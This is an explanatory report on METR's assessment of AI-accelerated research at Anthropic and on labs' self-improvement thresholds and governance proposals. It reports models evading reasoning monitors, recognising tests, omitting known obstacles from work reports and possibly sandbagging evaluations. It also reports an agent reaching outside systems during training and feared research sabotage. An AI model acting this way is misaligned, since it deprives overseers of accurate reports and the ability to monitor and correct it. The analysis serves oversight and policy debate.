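METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. Its staff had spent eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

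METR held about fifteen interviews with key staff and received internal data, including:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models
- records of how efficient Anthropic's algorithms had become
- the amount of computing used in training
- staff numbers, and which staff had contributed to which advances
- spending on AI agents
- surveys in which staff estimated how much AI helped them
- documents about research that AI had done autonomously.

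Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data.

In return for this access, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages and could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

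Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a fuller explanation in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and might also show others how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Outsiders can't tell whether a given redaction is meant to protect the public or the business, because withholding the same facts could do both.

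METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. It kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether its findings depended on that evidence. Even with access to all the evidence, researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it, and much of it had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic's earlier public account was also less informative than its private one. In August it said publicly that AI had sped up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

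The private version also described its central estimate as more likely to be too high than too low, so the public statement was defensible. But a reader would hardly have guessed how close the estimate was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold (covered in the next section). METR said the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

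### Two years of progress in one

METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it, according to METR, as quoted in Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*.

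The result depends on how METR does the analysis:

| Estimate | Current rate ÷ earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1–2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would make the later growth look faster by comparison. In the example above, if the true earlier rate had been 13.6 points a year instead of 10, the current 19 would be only 1.4 times as fast. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks than Anthropic does, which would make their scores a poor guide to Anthropic's progress.

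The estimate also depends on models that the public can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training in July, August–September and September–October 2026, respectively. The blogger Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that, from released models alone, one could argue that Anthropic's progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. An earlier estimate, published with one of Anthropic's Haiku models, was about 1.7. Adding the recent internal models raised it to about 1.9.

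METR says its estimate of the acceleration, 1.9, could be too high because AECI concentrates on tasks whose results can be checked, and because Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The estimate could also be too low because some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than models' effects in the real world.

METR's conclusion covers "well-specified tasks", which a program or a language model can grade. Such tasks are also the easiest to train on, as DeepSeek-R1 showed. Anthropic's models may therefore be improving twice as fast at these tasks without improving as fast at choosing a research direction or managing a project whose goal keeps changing.

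### Why training compute doesn't explain it

Faster progress could also come from more training compute, which usually makes a model better. But Anthropic was already increasing its training compute before October 2025, so compute could explain the faster progress only if it also started growing faster.

Under the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, a company that multiplied its training compute by about 2.7 every year would gain 6.5 ECI points a year from compute alone. To gain 13 points a year this way, it would have to multiply its compute by about 7.3 (2.7 × 2.7) every year.

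A change of that size would be hard to miss in the company's records. METR had figures for training compute in many areas of Anthropic's work and is confident that faster growth in that compute didn't cause the acceleration.

Outsiders had been unable to settle this. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, written before METR's assessment, suggested that Mythos Preview's score might have risen suddenly because the model was unusually large. If so, progress would slow again once compute returned to its trend. METR's finding is evidence against compute as the explanation for the whole year, though compute could still have helped with that one model.

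METR ruled out only one alternative explanation, faster growth in training compute. The explanation could also be that Anthropic hired more researchers, found a few unusually good ideas or ran more experiments.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but says this estimate is substantially uncertain. It thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

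One simple reading of the 80% is that AI accounts for that share of the extra speed. A rate of 1.9 is 0.9 above the old rate, and 80% of 0.9 is 0.72. Without the additional help from AI, Anthropic would then be progressing at about 1.18 times its old rate, and AI would be multiplying that by about 1.6. If the true acceleration were 1.3, the same calculation would give a factor of about 1.23.

The staff's own estimates are far higher. In informal polls and interviews, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express. A few months earlier, staff using Mythos 5 had reported about half that gain.

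There are good reasons to distrust such numbers. In May, METR (2026) had criticised a survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and concluded that it provided little evidence about the overall risk. In METR's own survey (2026), the median answer was that AI had made people three times as fast, but respondents said it had raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. Speed can rise more than value when AI lets people do more minor tasks. Someone who now makes nine charts in the time three used to take is three times as fast, but the six extra charts may add little to the research.

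Even if an estimate of staff productivity is accurate, progress wouldn't speed up by the same factor, because research also needs computing power. Suppose the pace of progress grows with the square root of researchers' productivity, so doubling the pace requires researchers to be four times as productive. A 12-fold productivity gain would then make progress about 3.5 times as fast, which is more than METR found. To make progress 1.6 times as fast, AI would have to make researchers about 2.6 times as productive.

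That is below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff had reported for Mythos Preview. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research considered a gain that large very unlikely. Its test is stricter than asking people how productive they feel. Anthropic would have to value its AI as much as having employees who, without AI, did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings, thinking and writing.

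METR's interviewees said that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. METR also concluded that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own. The feedback loop METR measured therefore still depended on Anthropic's researchers.

### Research without an answer key

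Tests outside the company help explain why. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each paper, the agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results.

Using unpublished papers meant the agents couldn't have learned the answers in training. It also meant that people who had spent months on the same question could grade the agents' work, whereas ordinary peer reviewers are overstretched and often disagree.

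The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and did all the engineering without human help, but made no substantial progress on the research questions. The original authors rejected both resulting papers. Another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, gave a similar result.

Two papers are a small sample, and the original authors may have favoured their own approach. The models were also weaker than the ones Anthropic was using internally by October. But the result is compatible with METR's. If engineering takes up half of researchers' time and agents do all of it, the researchers can complete twice as many projects even if the agents answer none of the research questions.

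*RSI Arena* (2026) tested a part of AI development that has more feedback. Ten agents started from the same base model, which could continue text but wasn't yet a useful assistant, and each had six days to train it into one. The goal was a model that people would find useful in general, whereas an earlier test, PostTrainBench, gave agents a single benchmark to aim for. The researchers scored the finished models on 20 benchmarks and had people choose between the models' answers.

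Each agent then received the comparisons that included its own model and had three more days to improve the model. This tests whether an agent can learn from users' reactions as well as from benchmark scores. It also risks the sycophancy that OpenAI encountered with GPT-4o.

Benchmark progress and people's ratings had a correlation of 0.73, where 1 would be perfect agreement. An agent that kept whichever version scored best on the benchmarks would therefore usually, but not always, keep the version users liked most.

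The ten agents also used similar methods, which may limit what a company gains from running many of them. None of them was building its own successor, because they only post-trained a base model they were given, and a model gets most of its knowledge from the initial training.

*TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts on experimental research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. Engineering tests reveal little about this ability, but the value of an agent's engineering could depend on it. Suppose that one in five of a good researcher's experiments leads to an improvement, and one in 50 of an agent's. The agent has to run ten times as many experiments to find as many improvements. If computing power is scarce, the company would do better to let the researcher choose the experiments and have the agent do the rest, which is roughly the division of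 labour METR's interviewees described.

Taste is also harder to train than coding. A test can show that code is faulty within seconds, but a research direction may take months to succeed or fail, and researchers never learn what the directions they didn't pursue would have produced.

### What a rate of 1.9 says about self-sustaining acceleration

Acceleration sustains itself only if progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs. METR compared the average rate in two periods, so its main figure can't distinguish a single increase in speed from the start of a continuing one. Here are two invented cases:

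| Year | Points gained, single increase | Points gained, continuing acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 19 | 19 |
| 4 | 19 | 36 |
| 5 | 19 | 69 |

Anthropic is at the end of year 3, when the two cases are still identical. A single increase could happen, for example, if AI took over most of the coding and then had little effect on the remaining work.

Rates within the past year would be more informative. An average of 1.9 could come from a steady 1.9, or from 1.5 in the first half of the year and 2.3 in the second. METR remarked that some growth rates had recently risen further, which suggests the second pattern. But KSL reports that the redactions limited METR's ability to publish more detailed estimates, so outsiders can't see how large or consistent that rise was.

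Outside inputs have also changed, and AI labour itself requires chips. Peter Wildeford, whom Zvi quotes, estimates that AI companies use something like 10,000 times as much computing to run their own models for themselves as ordinary users have. If Anthropic had to keep multiplying that computing to maintain its speed, METR would be right to attribute the acceleration to AI, but the acceleration wouldn't be self-sustaining.

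The figure is still evidence that the loop has become strong. METR had thought a marked acceleration unlikely, because new ideas get harder to find and progress depends heavily on compute. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI must have raised research productivity by more than it raised the pace of progress. This makes METR's figure hard to compare directly with the threshold of 15% per ECI point.

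METR also looked for obstacles that might slow the loop down, and found no sign that algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data would seriously limit progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this, because its view of the obstacles changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. Zvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of these obstacles, which is the part of the report outsiders would most need to judge whether the acceleration can continue.

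### How forecasters reacted

Zvi writes that the assessment led many people to expect advanced AI sooner, though his own views changed only slightly. He puts current progress several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He thinks a naive extrapolation puts fully automated AI research less than a year away. But he adds that the estimates could be wrong or progress could still hit a bottleneck.

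Some earlier forecasts were much lower. According to Zvi, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. The top of that range is the lowest speedup METR would find unsurprising, so METR's assessment suggests his forecast was too low but doesn't rule it out.

Benjamin Todd, also quoted by Zvi, extrapolated Anthropic's figures for the share of research that Claude leads. He expects Claude to be leading the company's internal research by mid-2027, and thinks that research could be close to fully automated by the end of that year. The published shares for February and August 2026 are consistent with very different growth curves. If February's figure was 1%, a straight line through the two points reaches about 68% in June 2027 and 93% in December. If the odds that Claude leads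 a piece of work instead keep growing by the same factor every six months, the share reaches 92% as early as February 2027. If the easiest work to hand over went first, the share could also level off well below either projection.

People disagree about how much to conclude from the assessment, including METR's own team. Most, but not all, of the staff who worked on the project shared the estimate of a doubling. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions match his own, but that it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

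Naam, who considered the loop five to ten times too weak, published his estimate before METR's assessment appeared. On the simple reading above, AI contributes a factor of about 1.6 at Anthropic, the same as the rise in experiments per researcher that Naam reported for OpenAI. The two numbers measure different things at different companies, but their similarity suggests that Naam and METR disagree more about how quickly AI's help will grow than about how much it helps today.

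## Rules for when to stop: self-improvement thresholds

METR's estimate had a practical consequence for Anthropic, which had already decided that it would need stronger safeguards once AI doubled its pace of progress. This is an example of a capability threshold. The developer decides in advance what it will do when AI reaches a specified level of ability or speed.

Thresholds guide the people who decide whether a loop may continue. In September 2026, OpenAI said that people still "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems", according to Fortune (2026). If these people wait until a model is finished to ask what would make it too dangerous, they will be under pressure to release a valuable product before competitors catch up.

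### What the thresholds measure

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels. A High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical one could open new routes. OpenAI applies these levels to biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for self-improvement, High and Critical. A model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it fully automates AI research, which OpenAI would recognise by either an agent that outperforms human research scientists or a large and lasting increase in research speed.

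Anthropic's threshold is "dramatic acceleration", the point at which AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has one threshold for speed and one for ability.

| Threshold | Measures | Condition | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Ability | As useful as a good research engineer assisting every researcher | Safeguards before deployment |
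| OpenAI, Critical | Ability or speed | A superhuman research scientist, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the 2024 time, sustained for several months | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic, dramatic acceleration | Speed | Two years of progress in one | Stronger security and internal monitoring |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Speed | AI has made progress substantially faster than in the past | Tighter security and a safety review |
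| Google DeepMind, automation | Ability | Can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Tighter security and a safety review |

Only OpenAI's Critical level comes with an explicit halt, and the halt can be short. GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in September 2026. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI had temporarily slowed development while it strengthened its protections. OpenAI then released the model.

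### GPT-6.2 Astra reaches High

In July 2026, none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached High for self-improvement, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). In November, OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Astra did, which made it the first model at that level that the company had released externally. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol fell short. Zvi, who reviewed the system card for the two models, lists the five tests behind the decision:

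| Test | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find out from code and logs why an OpenAI experiment failed |
| KernelGen 1P | Write a small program that does a calculation faster on an OpenAI chip and gives the same output |
| NanoGPT | Cut the time needed to train a small language model to a set accuracy |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a trained model at a given task within a fixed budget |
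| MLE-Bench Revised | Train a model on competition data and predict examples it hasn't seen |

Zvi calls the result on the NanoGPT training-speed task a huge jump. He takes it as a sign of how quickly AI can go from not very helpful to very helpful once it is good enough at a task. But as with Anthropic's similar test, the gain may not carry over to research as a whole.

The tests measure separate skills, while OpenAI's definition of High concerns how much a model helps OpenAI's researchers overall. All five give the model a problem to work on, and none tests whether it can judge which experiments are worth running. Zvi thinks five tests are too few for a complete assessment but good enough when combined with experience of using the model inside the company.

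A general capability score would have been a poor substitute. Astra scored only slightly higher than Sol on OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, but only Astra reached High.

OpenAI worries most that a model could corrupt the research that later decisions depend on. It might alter test results, produce unsuitable training data, add security holes to research software or mislead researchers about an experiment. Such work could look ordinary enough to pass automated checks and human review, and could weaken the safety measures for future models. OpenAI also worries that research agents might obtain login details or model weights and run without authorisation.

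In response, OpenAI expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour and contained models more tightly during internal training and testing. It also restricted who can use the most permissive versions of Astra. This restriction protects against misuse by customers but does little about the research loop.

The system card also contains reasons to doubt the monitoring. The new model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests, and it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Both GPT-6.2 models were also more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. An agent that did this when summarising an experiment would mislead researchers in the way OpenAI fears, whether or not it meant to. Zvi adds that, for now, monitors that see both the reasoning and the actions can catch specific attempts at sabotage or escape.

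It is also odd to apply a self-improvement threshold at external release, because a model starts to affect OpenAI's research as soon as the company's researchers use it. OpenAI had already been using both GPT-6.2 models internally, with controls similar to those for customers. Astra is the first *externally released* model at this level, so an unreleased one may have reached it earlier.

### Had Anthropic already crossed its threshold?

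In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached the two-years-in-one threshold. Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic then invited METR to examine the claim. In its review, METR thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed this early-warning threshold.

On November 2, Anthropic told prospective investors in a stock-market filing that no current model had reached the threshold but that future models might soon. Three days later, METR published its estimate of a rough doubling. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the study as her colleagues' work, compared it with Anthropic's policy and said, as quoted by Zvi, that "it looks like the 'dramatic acceleration' threshold has already been crossed."

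Anthropic changed its position within a week. In an updated filing on November 10, it indicated that the threshold should be treated as already reached, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, a Romanian report based on Gizmodo's coverage. Reaching the threshold doesn't mean Claude can improve itself without people. The policy applies when Anthropic observes or expects a doubling, so the company could act without determining whether one had already happened.

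The wide range around METR's estimate would have made it difficult to tell whether the threshold had been reached. The answer also depends on whether the threshold covers only the speed that AI itself adds or the whole increase. AI's own contribution is a factor of about 1.6 on the simple reading in the previous section, which is below the threshold. The whole increase is a factor of 1.9, which is almost at the threshold.

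Later in November, Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that chief executive Dario Amodei said the company needed time to protect its technology from theft and make its models behave more reliably. He called the delay a precaution rather than a response to an incident, and said it would last longer if progress was unsatisfactory by January. Smaller research projects continued. Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited the internal use of another.

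### Too late, self-certified and undefined

It takes a long time to confirm that AI progress has crossed a speed threshold. METR's study took 11 weeks, and if Anthropic were moving at twice its old pace, it would have made 22 weeks' worth of progress in that time. The problem is worse for OpenAI's Critical level. Suppose a generation of models took 20 weeks in 2024 and now takes four. OpenAI would produce three more generations if it waited three months to confirm that the new speed will last.

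In its November 2 filing, Anthropic admitted that it had failed to identify past accelerations before they happened and might fail again, as the Romanian article *Anthropic avertizează asupra riscului de a pierde controlul asupra inteligenței artificiale* reports.

Ability tests can give an earlier warning, but only if the model does its best. On OpenAI's own biology tests for the High level, GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor, while the outside group Sequitur Research found large improvements. Zvi suspects that the model recognised some tests and held back. That is a guess, but if a model did the same on self-improvement tests, it would cross the threshold before anyone noticed. The best way to handle both problems is to act on a forecast, as Anthropic did on November 10.

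Another objection is that developers judge themselves. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, and senior management can accept or reject the advice. A board committee oversees these decisions. Outside reviewers need the company's permission, as METR did at Anthropic.

Anthropic has offered six METR staff "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes this as far less independence than bank examiners have. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish thinks the METR study supports having evaluators inside the company, because reviewers with more access can form a clearer picture (ETV Bharat). But access alone wouldn't let a reviewer overrule the company.

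Developers have also set thresholds without working out what to do when a model reaches them. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time a model reached the third. When Claude Opus 4 triggered the third level in May 2025, the company hadn't publicly defined the fourth, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that its current one defined which capabilities would require the fourth level. The current policy didn't include the detailed warning-sign tests that the company had originally promised.

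The third version of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, relies more on reporting. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi describes a risk report every three to six months, a safety roadmap, and points at which the chief executive, the board and others can veto a major advance in capabilities. Because Anthropic can change the policy at any time, he reads it as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Flexibility is useful because rules written in 2023 could hardly have anticipated the agents of 2026, but it also means that outsiders have to trust the company when its commercial interest in continuing is strongest.

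### Safety cases and the September pause

In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety cases before large training runs. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. It requires the developer to show that a run is acceptable before it starts, whereas a threshold lets training continue until someone shows that a model has become dangerous.

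For a training run, such a safety case might argue that agents can't reach the internet, that monitors would notice if they did, and that staff could stop the run in time, with evidence for each claim. To write one before the Hugging Face attack, someone at OpenAI would have had to reconcile the agents' supposed isolation with the internet access that one team had already seen. The developer would still be certifying itself if it both wrote and approved the safety case.

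That month OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. This pause was separate from, and broader than, the two-week pause in reinforcement learning it had announced in August. The Greek news site InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, connects the broader pause with a series of security incidents, including one in which an agent gained access to a public chatbot during a training task. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that the pause put the company at a real competitive disadvantage and that the company couldn't tell whether other developers were following comparable standards.

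### Limits that rise with confidence

That essay, which chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman published on November 30, proposes common standards based on two principles. The first is that there should be limits on how far AI can surpass people, though these limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. The second is that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system might escape human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding.

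OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of 1/4 every time, its perplexity is 4. More generally,

perplexity = 1 ÷ (geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct tokens)

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based on perplexity, a measure on which a lower number means better predictions, on November 22. He wanted developers to commit to not crossing these limits until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's monitors of written reasoning. He also warned that AI could help produce fundamental advances in training methods as early as 2027, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

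Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies. One reason is that models divide text into tokens differently. If a model treats a word as one token and gives it a probability of 1/16, its perplexity on that word is 16. A model that splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, though both models assign the whole word the same probability.

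He also concedes that perplexity doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. This omission matters more for feedback loops. R1-Zero's gains came from reinforcement learning after its base model had finished learning to predict text, and the Darwin Gödel Machine improved without changing its model's weights. A limit based on perplexity alone could miss both kinds of improvement, so the "other evaluations" that OpenAI wants to use alongside it would need to detect them.

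OpenAI would make the first threshold depend on whether people can still monitor the models. By that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra's greater success at evading monitors should count against going further. But OpenAI hasn't said where the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules (Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*). Outsiders also can't verify its published perplexity figures, because they come from its internal code. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot (NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026)).

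### A waiting period between generations

A few hours before OpenAI's essay appeared, Amodei proposed a law under which public agencies or licensed outside testers would examine advanced models, including those used only inside a company, and could block their training or deployment. He also proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait itself.

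A waiting period lengthens each cycle, and it slows a fast loop most. Waiting 90 days makes a six-month cycle about 50% longer, but if AI cuts the cycle to four weeks, the same wait makes it about four times as long. In practice the effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working on the successor with older models. The delay helps only if people use it to examine the new model and can detect what is wrong with it.

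### RAND's recommendations

Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) at RAND, an American policy institute, start from the premise that outsiders know little about AI self-improvement. Their paper, *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, classifies the ways AI contributes to its own improvement and recommends policies meant to work whether progress is fast or slow. They found that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors, which suggests that no publicly known model has reached OpenAI's Critical level.

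They also found no systematic reporting on three quantities:

- how much AI research companies have automated
- how much computing power goes to experiments directed by AI
- how much of the improvement in models comes from ideas generated by AI.

Regular figures for these would make a speed threshold easier to apply, because regulators could see a change developing without waiting for a special investigation like METR's.

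RAND also treats research agents as a current security problem. These agents have insider access to a laboratory's code, data and models, so an attacker who compromised one could subtly influence the systems it helps to build. Protecting against this doesn't require agreement on how close full automation is.

### What is binding

The self-improvement thresholds are voluntary company policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the company's own approach, which can go further than the law requires and may define catastrophic risk differently. A separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers legal duties such as those in the EU's AI Act.

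Anthropic has a similar split between its scaling policy and a "frontier compliance framework". The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin calls the framework weaker and says it has no binding provisions on internal deployment, which is where a research loop runs. He also criticises the company for dropping its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when it can't provide enough assurance about risk. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei replied by listing costly decisions Anthropic had made for safety's sake, including delaying its Mythos model and supporting SB 53, a California AI law. Those decisions are evidence of the company's intentions, but they don't oblige it to make similar ones in future.

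OpenAI's proposed standards would depend on agreement between developers and give governments no specific role. Amodei's waiting period would bind companies only if legislators adopted it. In the United States, requirements for independent audits are taking shape in state laws, agreements with the White House and negotiations in Congress, but companies still decide how much access organisations like METR get.
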